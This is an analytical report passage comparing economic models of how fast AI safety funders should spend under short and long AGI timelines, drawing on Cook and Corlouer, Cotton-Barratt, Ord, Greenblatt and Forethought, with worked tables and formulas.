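The ranges are there because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different places. For the hard case with a 2050 median, they give about 5%, 6.5% and 9%, all above the 3% or less that they thought AI safety funders were spending.

Greater difficulty raises the best spending rate when AGI is near and lowers it when AGI is far off. This is probably because a funder near the flat bottom of the curve does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part, but a median AGI date of 2030 leaves little time to save.

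The 2050 column is the closest to a thirty-year horizon, since 2050 was 28 years away in 2022. Cook and Corlouer call this a long timeline, but it assumes a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2075. A log-normal curve through those two points gives about a 14% chance of AGI within ten years and a 53% chance within thirty. Some of the recommended spending is therefore for AGI arriving at dates that a person certain of long timelines has ruled out.

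Choosing the wrong spending rate also matters less when AGI is further away. Cook and Corlouer compared their best schedules with spending a constant 4% a year. With medium difficulty, the best schedule raised the chance of success by at least 39% for a median AGI date of 2030 and 12% for 2050. In the hard case with a 2050 median, it raised the chance by only about 1.6%. These are relative gains, so a 1.6% improvement would raise a 20% chance of success to about 20.3%.

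Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at random and looked for a simple rule that did well across the results. The best fixed rate was 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before and 6% after. These figures come from a small number of samples, but they are much closer to Dickens's than the 35% is.

### A warning, and research that gets harder

The main results assume that nobody gets a clear warning. Cook and Corlouer also added what they call a fire alarm, after which funders know exactly when AGI will arrive. The chance of success rose by 36% if funders could spend 10% of their money in the final six months, and by 56% if they could spend 20% over the final year.

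A warning raised the best rate of spending before the alarm too, even though it might seem like a reason to save. The S-shaped curve may explain this. If last-minute work brings people to the steep part of the curve, their earlier work has a larger effect.

The size of these gains is unreliable, because the comparison between early and late spending changes with the unit of currency. Cook and Corlouer used an exponent of 0.3 for research before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If $100 million counts as 100 units, spending it early produces about 3 times as much research as spending it late (100^0.3 against 100^0.05). If the same sum counts as 100 million units, spending it early produces 100 times as much. Cook has acknowledged the problem. The problem doesn't affect the table of spending rates, which assumes no alarm.

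Cook and Corlouer also tested highly serial research, where progress comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. They modeled this by making research more expensive as it accumulates, and the best rate of spending rose. The best rate also rose when they made research cheaper as it accumulates. They found the serial result surprising and left it for later work.

In this model, more money always speeds up serial research a little, so its version of serial research is milder than serial depth. If some steps instead took a fixed number of years regardless of spending, a funder would have a stronger reason to start before the alarm.

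### The assumption behind spending nothing

Dickens assumes that the fund can turn money into research instantly and at any scale. Under this assumption, nobody has to train researchers or set up an institute first, so a fund that waits fifty years can still buy all the research it needs at the end.

A simplified example shows the effect of this assumption alone. Suppose a fund has $100 million and earns 5% a year, and AGI is certain to arrive in exactly thirty years. The table shows how much research the fund gets, first if every dollar buys the same amount, and then if each year's research equals that year's spending, in millions of dollars, raised to the power 0.3. The two columns use different units, so figures can be compared only within a column.

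| Plan | Every dollar buys the same | Haste is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Invest for thirty years, then spend it all | 432 | 6.2 |
| Spend an equal amount every year | 195 | 52.6 |
| Start at $2.5 million and raise spending by 7% a year | Less than 432 | 54.6 |

If a dollar buys the same amount of research however quickly the fund spends, the fund should spend nothing until the end. If spending quickly makes each dollar buy less, the best choice is the last plan, which spends 2.5% of the capital in the first year and about $19 million in the final year. AGI cannot arrive early in this example, so the only reason to start now is that spreading the work over thirty years produces more research than doing it all in one.

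The exponent is a guess, and Cook's 90% range for it ran from 0.1 to 0.6. Over that range, the best first-year spending falls from $3.2 million to $1 million. It never reaches zero because the formula makes the first dollar of any year extremely productive. Dickens's result of zero and Cook and Corlouer's result of steady spending are therefore largely consequences of how they modeled turning money into research, not discoveries about AGI.

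Evidence about how quickly the field can use money is more helpful. *AI safety philanthropic capital* projects donations from people and foundations made rich by AI companies. In its main scenario, $6.84 billion a year is available for safety, about thirty times the field's total funding in 2025, but the field can't absorb that much until 2033. *We need unhobbled donors* points out that organisations also need years to earn policymakers' trust, and that money given later can't easily replace those years.

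These delays are strong evidence that research can't be produced instantly. But if a field needs seven years to grow, a funder certain that AGI will arrive in 2056 could use the same evidence to justify waiting until the 2040s to do most of its spending.

The models also differ in how they treat leftover money. Dickens models a funder who wants to have some left after AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about whether AGI goes well. Cook guesses that capital most likely won't be useful after superintelligence, which is a reason to spend faster. A funder who expects to do a lot of good with money then should spend more slowly.

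In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder also has reason to spend sooner because influence becomes more expensive over time. They guessed that a dollar bought only 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much, because governments and large companies would be competing for the same people's attention.

They also assumed that the funder's capital was growing by 20% a year, slowing towards 8.5%, which should favour waiting. They based this on the wealth of effective altruist donors, which they put at $32.3 billion in October 2022. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed the next month. A funder who plans to wait thirty years has to allow for the chance of losing the money before spending it.

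Cook and Corlouer also found that saving was better when they modelled capacity instead of money. In this alternate model, skills, trust and general knowledge grow by 40% a year at first and 20% later, while direct work loses about 39% of its value each year. With a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan put at most about 3% of capacity a year into direct work. Both this model and Dickens's labour variant therefore favour building capacity if timelines are slow, at least if capacity really grows that fast.

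### What is left after thirty years?

Early research can become useless before AGI arrives, for instance because developers switch to a different kind of AI. If the chance of that is 2% a year, research done today keeps 0.98^30, or about 55%, of its expected value after thirty years. At 5% a year, it keeps about 21%.

Adding this to the example of the $100 million fund, with an exponent of 0.3, reduces the best first-year budget:

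| Yearly chance that a piece of research becomes useless | Expected value left after thirty years | Best first-year spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $2.5 million |
| 2% | 55% | $1.6 million |
| 5% | 21% | $0.7 million |
| 10% | 4% | $0.1 million |

Which row applies depends on the type of work. Cook guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, which implies that roughly 4 to 15% of the remaining useful research becomes obsolete each year. Work such as describing a problem that any AGI would have, or training teachers, might lose its usefulness much more slowly.

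Cook and Corlouer also used a discount rate of 2% a year to represent the chance of another catastrophe that would make all work on AGI pointless. This rate has the opposite effect on timing. Such a catastrophe would waste unspent money as well as finished research, so it gives no reason to wait. When they raised the rate, the best amount to spend early went up, because success in the cases where AGI came soon counted for relatively more. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly thirty years, the rate would reduce the value of every plan equally and leave the best schedule unchanged.

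How much to spend now depends on the shape of the AGI forecast as well as its median. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* compares a log-normal distribution with a Pareto distribution and finds that donations are much larger at the start under the Pareto distribution. The paper leaves out investment returns, so it can't settle whether to wait. But it recommends recalculating before each donation, since every year without AGI changes the forecast. Someone with long timelines can also do this instead of fixing a thirty-year schedule today.

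### Budgets for a whole society

Some newer models estimate how much a society should spend, rather than when a donor should spend it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what people will usually pay to avoid a small risk of death. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones tried, spending at least 1% of GDP was justified even with no weight on future generations.

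Spreading the same sum over thirty years would bring the 5% down to about 3.3%. But if AGI can't arrive for thirty years, many of today's older taxpayers will die before it does. A society that gave no weight to future generations should then pay less than 3.3%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a higher figure. It finds that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even using AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates. But that figure is the most the planner would give up for certain safety, which no real research programme can offer. It isn't a sensible budget for work that might fail.

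### Eighteen months instead of thirty years

Some of the newest work on timing covers only the last months before AI overtakes human experts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the 18 months after AI fully automates software engineering. In the model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, developing more capable models and doing safety research. Safety research may be more productive later, but delaying it leaves the earlier months unprotected.

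A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), finds that a company taking computing power from customers for safety research should usually take more of it early. In the main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is a judgement borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Gan's model assumes no safety knowledge at the start of the period, so it leaves out work done decades earlier. The benefit of that work is easy to add, though. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. If earlier researchers had already halved the hazard at every stage, the total would be 0.693 and the chance of catastrophe would be 50%. The company gets about the same reduction by moving computing power away from its customers.

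But in Gan's scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research could achieve the same halving in 2.9 months. If that is realistic, a short pause could replace decades of early work, provided the company agreed to pause and its rivals didn't overtake it.

### Saving for the last few years

Large donors are having a similar argument about their own money. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, William MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that philanthropists should save most of their money until AI is rapidly improving AI. Investments might grow 10 to 100 times by then, and AI workers could do jobs that charities now struggle to fill. MacAskill worries that the plan would fail if giving well depends on real-world lessons that people can learn only one after another.

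Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which makes grants itself, thinks 30 to 50% would be better, because organisations need time to find out what works and donors need practice. It also argues that other donors own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow too. In its example, $1 billion could be half of this year's philanthropic funding, but if it grew tenfold it would be only 1% of a later total of $1 trillion.

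Both sides are planning for an intelligence explosion within years, but a donor who expects AGI in thirty years has time to practise and to build organisations, both with a small part of their money. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* describes patient donors as having a very high bar for funding, but still funding exceptional projects when they find them.

How much to spend now also depends on what other donors spend. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates the philanthropic wealth connected with OpenAI and Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion, and describes spending of about 10% a year as plausible, which would be $40 billion across all causes. If much of that goes to AI safety in the next decade because the donors expect AGI soon, someone who expects AGI in the 2050s may do more good by saving for the years after that money has run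 out.

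## How much of the case rests on a small chance that AGI comes soon?

A funder whose median date for AGI is in the 2050s may still spend most of its safety budget on the next ten years, because AGI could arrive in that time. For example, the spending rates that Cook and Corlouer recommend for a 2050 median partly reflect the chance of AGI within a decade. To find out how much the case for early work depends on that small chance, we can set it to zero and see which arguments still hold.

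### A risk that has to be near

In *The basic argument for AI safety*, the philosopher Richard Y Chappell explicitly relies on a small chance that AGI comes soon. He argues that people will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He adds the principle that people should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction, or of humanity losing control of its future. He considers the risk credible if there is a 1% chance that a technology humanity might not survive will arrive within a decade. He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

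Someone who is certain that AGI is at least thirty years away can accept that superintelligence is coming and will be dangerous, and still reject Chappell's conclusion, because his principle covers only near-term risks. To reach the same conclusion about a distant AGI, Chappell would need something like Russell's rule that the time to start depends on how long the preparation takes. Chappell's argument is short because it needs no claims about slow research or late warnings, but it does require some chance that AGI will come soon.

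Most of the discussion under his post was therefore about the 1%. The commenter who thought the true figure was far lower argued that today's language models can't work out what they are missing and learn it efficiently, so we can learn little about AGI from their progress. In the 1840s, Luigi Menabrea and Ada Lovelace wrote about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and Menabrea was already excited about machines carrying out the ideas of an intelligent being. Engineers didn't finish ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, until 1945.

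Chappell replied that Lovelace and Menabrea should have given rapid progress a small chance, even if they were 99% sure of hitting an obstacle. He suggested imagining a list, made at the end of history, of the fifty greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. If the present would be on the list, he thought this decade should be given more probability than an average one. Another commenter, David Mathers, started from a 25% chance of AGI within a century, which comes to 2.5% a decade if every decade is equally likely. He thought even a fifth of that, 0.5%, was worth worrying about.

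Chappell makes the stronger argument here. His critic has to be almost certain about a question on which experts disagree, and AI's results in mathematics since their exchange have made that certainty harder to defend. But the critic also objected that many companies and universities already work on AI safety, and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. These objections don't require certainty about when AGI will arrive, so Chappell can be right about the 1% without having answered them. The second is stronger if AGI is thirty years away.

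Some people distrust any argument that rests on a small probability and call it Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a slim chance of infinite happiness is a good reason to believe in God. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, thinks people use the word too freely. He says hardly anyone would apply it to voting, fighting in a war, or entering a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning if the tickets were worth more than they cost. His examples show that a small chance can be a good reason to act, but not that it is the best one, and someone with long timelines may have other reasons to start safety work early.

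### Why an unlikely date can deserve more work

Cotton-Barratt (2015) made the most explicit case for preparing for early AGI even if it is unlikely, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He accepted that AGI was much more likely to come late than soon. But only people working now can prepare for AGI that comes soon, whereas many later researchers can also prepare for AGI that comes late. If each extra researcher adds less than the one before, someone working now may do more good by preparing for the early date, despite its lower probability.

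Cotton-Barratt divided the future into two periods. "Soon" meant within twenty years and "later" meant twenty to seventy years away, so his later period begins ten years before the long timelines discussed here. He left out AGI more than seventy years away. In his model, the value v of a little extra work on either problem is

v = p × m

where p is the chance of facing the problem and m is the chance that the extra work solves it.

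Nobody knows how hard either problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt therefore assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort. Suppose, for illustration, that solving the problem takes between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and that the amount required is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years then raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 also raises it by 25 points but takes ten times as many extra researcher-years, so each one adds a tenth as much to the chance of success.

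In symbols, if the total effort is r, the chance of success is a + b ln r, and its slope is b/r. An extra year of work is therefore worth less in proportion to the total that everyone will have done by the deadline. Cotton-Barratt also multiplied by the work's relevance, n, to allow for nearsightedness. If b is the same for both problems, it cancels when we compare them:

v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

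The ratio for total effort is inverted, unlike the others, because an additional researcher contributes less to a crowded problem. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each ratio, plus another he needed for a separate model.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance, soon to later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
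| Total effort, later to soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 5 | 3 | 1–10 |

Multiplying the median estimates (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) gives 3.3, so an extra year of direct work was worth about three times as much if it was aimed at AGI coming soon rather than later. This was true even though the median estimate made AGI less than a quarter as likely to come soon as to come later. Most of the advantage came from the estimators' expectation that the later problem would receive ten times as much work.

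This calculation assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that effort on each problem grows exponentially, driven by the work people have already done. Someone who adds 1% to the work done so far then also adds 1% to the total at the deadline. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% raises the chance of success by the same amount however large the total is and whenever the deadline falls. A year of work therefore does most good on the problem with the least work behind it, because it adds the largest percentage there. If h is the work done so far, the comparison becomes

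v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon)/p(later) × h(later)/h(soon)

With the median estimates, this is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work aimed at the later period was worth about one and a half times as much. The growth model favors the later period because it assumes that effort keeps growing until AGI arrives instead of levelling off. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models.

These estimates are rough. They came from five to eight people at one institute, who discussed only the probabilities before estimating them. Multiplying the lowest estimates together gives 0.12 for direct work, and multiplying the highest gives 153. No one is known to have given all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt noted that using a different person's figures might reverse the answer. He concluded that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other, and tentatively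 that people should do more to prepare for the case where AGI comes soon.

He also suspected that people avoid such work for a bad reason. If someone gives AGI a 1% chance of coming soon, 99 times out of 100 it won't, and the estimate will look foolish afterwards. Few people want to spend twenty years on a project that will probably seem like a waste of time.

### With no chance of early AGI

The median probability ratio of 0.22 means that if AGI comes within seventy years, there is an 18% chance that it comes in the first twenty. In the next table, that chance varies while the other estimates stay at their medians. Figures above 1 favour work aimed at the scenario where AGI comes soon.

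| Chance that AGI comes soon | Direct work | Work that attracts more work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 3 |
| 18% | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

For direct work, preparing for AGI within twenty years and preparing for it in the fifty years after that are equally good if the chance of early AGI is about 6%. For attracting more work, they are equally good if the chance is 25%. A risk can therefore be credible by Chappell's standard but too small to be the best target. On these figures, someone who gave AGI only a 1% chance of coming within twenty years would do better to prepare for the later period.

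The zeros in the bottom row mean that work useful only for early AGI is worthless if AGI can't come early. They don't show whether work for the later period is worth doing. Cotton-Barratt assumed that AI safety was valuable and asked only how to divide the effort. Every ratio in the table would be the same if both kinds of work were a thousand times less useful than he thought.

We can still use his estimates to calculate how much value a general project would lose if AGI were certain not to come soon. Suppose a piece of research would help whenever AGI came. If its direct value is 1 unit in the later period, it is 3.3 in the soon period, for a total of 4.3. Someone who becomes certain that AGI won't come soon moves the 18% probability of the soon period to the later one. This raises the later value to 1.22 but removes the 3.3, so the project loses 72% of its direct value. The value of attracting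 more work falls from 1.66 units to 1.22, a loss of only 27%.

On these figures, the small chance of early AGI accounts for most of the value of early research but less than half of the value of building the field. Someone who rules out early AGI should therefore shift from research towards field-building, much as Ord recommended in 2014.

The remaining value may still be large. Suppose the later problem will receive 100,000 researcher-years in total, its difficulty is as uncertain as in the earlier example, and a year of research now is worth a tenth of a year near the deadline. If AGI is certain to come in the later period, one extra researcher-year now has about a 1 in 9 million chance of turning failure into success. If failure would kill eight billion people, that extra year saves about 870 lives on average.

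Very few jobs do that much good, and this one does it even if AGI comes late. But a researcher hired near the deadline would save ten times as many, so a funder that can keep the salary money until then should do so, as Hanson argues. Cotton-Barratt's models don't settle whether to wait, because they compare two things people could do now and leave out doing the work later. For someone certain of long timelines, the important choice is between doing the work now and doing it later. That choice depends on whether the work has to happen in sequence, how much warning will come, and whether the number of recruits can grow tenfold, none of which requires AGI to be near.

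### Planning for a spread of dates

Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, recommended planning for the whole range of dates that experts find credible instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Ord thought the experts' own forecasts supported this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and has a reputation for short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. He considered 2028 the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. He also gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

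Kokotajlo's position is therefore the reverse of the one this section began with. He expects AGI soon, but the small chance that it comes late gives him some reason to support slow projects.

Ord warned against using uncertainty about when AGI will arrive as an excuse. A minister who hears that it might come next year or in twenty years may pick the date that suits them, but Ord told Wiblin (2026) that governments have to prepare for both. They also can't wait for the experts to agree, because he expects the uncertainty to last until AGI is almost here, when only the bluntest measures will be available.

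Ord's list of slow projects includes writing books, founding organisations, building movements, starting research fields and doing foundational research. He had hesitated to write another book because a book takes about five years to have an effect and AGI might arrive before then. But he thought transformative AI had only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving that soon, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

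If F(d) is the chance that AGI arrives within d years, a project that takes d years to produce results keeps 1 − F(d) of its value. The next table applies this formula to the three beliefs about when AGI will arrive, introduced at the beginning of the report. It includes only the risk of finishing too late, not the possibility that AGI never comes.

| Years until the project pays off | Certainly thirty or more | Median of thirty | Date unknown |
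|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| 20 | 100% | 72% | 60% |
| 30 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A small chance of early AGI counts against slow projects, because they might finish too late. Someone certain that AGI is at least thirty years away doesn't face that risk. So if the chance of early AGI falls to zero, this part of Ord's case gets stronger, while Chappell's argument fails.

The 80% is a share of the project's original value, and Ord has to defend that value separately. He does so by pointing to growth. In 2009 he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to give part of their income to effective charities, and seventeen years later more than 10,000 people had joined. He also believes that his book *The Precipice* led many people to work on the largest risks. Both examples are his successes, and most books and charities achieve much less. But a project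 that might grow a thousandfold would still be well worth starting if it lost a fifth of its value.

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for the chance that AGI arrives first. He thinks governments do too little about the possibility that AGI comes very soon, while people who already work on AI safety may do too much.

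A commenter on his essay disagreed about the second group. The commenter said that many of them study problems other than alignment, but that hardly any of their reports discuss how to solve those problems if AGI came within a few years. He and the commenter could both be right, since alignment researchers and policy researchers may be making opposite mistakes.

### Do short timelines offer more leverage?

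Greenblatt agreed with Ord that forecasts should be broad, but replied that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He also thought that the same work does more good if AGI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and there will be more danger to remove. The world will have changed less, which makes it easier to see what would help, and people tend to think more practically about things that are close.

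Ord accepts some of this, agreeing with Wiblin that work for short timelines is more neglected, more concrete, and aimed at the period when society is least prepared. These are essentially the crowding and relevance ratios in Cotton-Barratt's model, and the 2015 median estimates of both also favored work for short timelines. Anyone who thinks early AGI is a real possibility therefore has good reason to work on that scenario more than its probability alone would suggest.

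The argument from danger is weaker, because greater danger is a reason to do more work only if that work can reduce it. Oscar Delaney writes in *What timelines to act on* that if AGI will probably go well, most of the remaining danger may lie in the cases where it comes unusually early, so people should work on those cases. He adds that if AGI will almost certainly go badly, the best hope may be that it comes late, and work that makes the most of the extra time could be more useful.

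In Forethought's note on leverage, MacAskill and Mia Taylor add that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. They compared scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, they multiplied their estimates of the chances that people would avoid extreme concentrations of power, avoid other catastrophes, put good enough values in charge, and then reason and cooperate well.

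| Estimated value of a future without AI takeover, where 1 is best | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The 2035 future was about 30% better than the 2027 one on Taylor's figures and about 50% better on MacAskill's. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. Forethought believed that experienced people who could start work at once might manage the larger reduction. Funders probably couldn't, because money takes time to spend well. Work on improving the future, as opposed to preventing a takeover, seemed to have the most leverage if AGI was more than ten years away.

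MacAskill and Taylor say they might have reached a different ranking on another day. The dates near the end of the range matter most for this question. Their low figures for 2045 come mainly from the greater chance that an authoritarian government would lead AI development by then. That is a guess about world politics two decades ahead, and nobody has much evidence for extending it to 2056. Their point that leverage differs between kinds of work still holds, so there is no single answer for everyone.

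Greenblatt's most important claim for people with long timelines is that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes later, more than the other way round. If so, preparing for early AGI would cost them little even if it never came early. A simple comparison shows how much this has to be true. Suppose one project is aimed at early AGI and another at late AGI, and each is worth 1 unit if its date is right, except that early AGI multiplies the value of any work by g. The early project keeps a share t of its value if AGI comes late, and the late project keeps a share u if AGI comes early. If the chance of early AGI is p, the early project is better when

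p × g × (1 − u) > (1 − p) × (1 − t)

With the invented values g = 3 and u = 0.2, a 10% chance of early AGI means the early project has to keep at least 73% of its value in the late case. If the chance is 50%, which is close to Greenblatt's forecast, the early project is better even if it keeps none. If the chance is zero, the early project can at best match the alternative, and only if it keeps all of its value.

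His advice therefore follows mostly from his forecast, and someone who gives early AGI a 10% chance needs the claim about transfer to be largely true. It probably is if the later date for AGI is 2035 and companies are still building on today's methods, but that is much less likely if the date is 2056. Cook guessed that at most 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful in 2050. Researchers would keep more of their skill than that, so projects that train people are most likely to pass.

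Working as if AGI were near can also do harm if it isn't. One commenter replying to Greenblatt complained that companies such as Anthropic use short timelines to justify building the most advanced models themselves. Another replied that AI companies would behave the same way without that excuse. But OpenAI's founders were partly driven by fear that Google would build AGI first, so beliefs about when AGI will arrive have probably affected what some developers did.

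Delaney gives a further reason to prepare for short timelines first. If AGI turns out to be far away, people who prepared for an early date will have time to replan, but people who prepared for a late date can't recover the lost years if it comes early. He makes an exception for work that nobody can rush at the end, such as building a community. That exception covers most of what Ord and others recommend to people who expect AGI in thirty years. People can still prepare for both early and late dates, and Ord told Wiblin that he would rather have different people specialise in different dates than have everyone bet on the same one.

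Delaney tentatively suggests that people plan for the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. For the three beliefs in the earlier table, that date is about 13 years away if the arrival date is unknown, 21 years away if the median is thirty years, and 45 years away for the person who is certain that AGI is at least thirty years off. Although the rule is designed to favour short timelines, that last person would plan for 2071, when almost everyone now working on AI safety will have retired.
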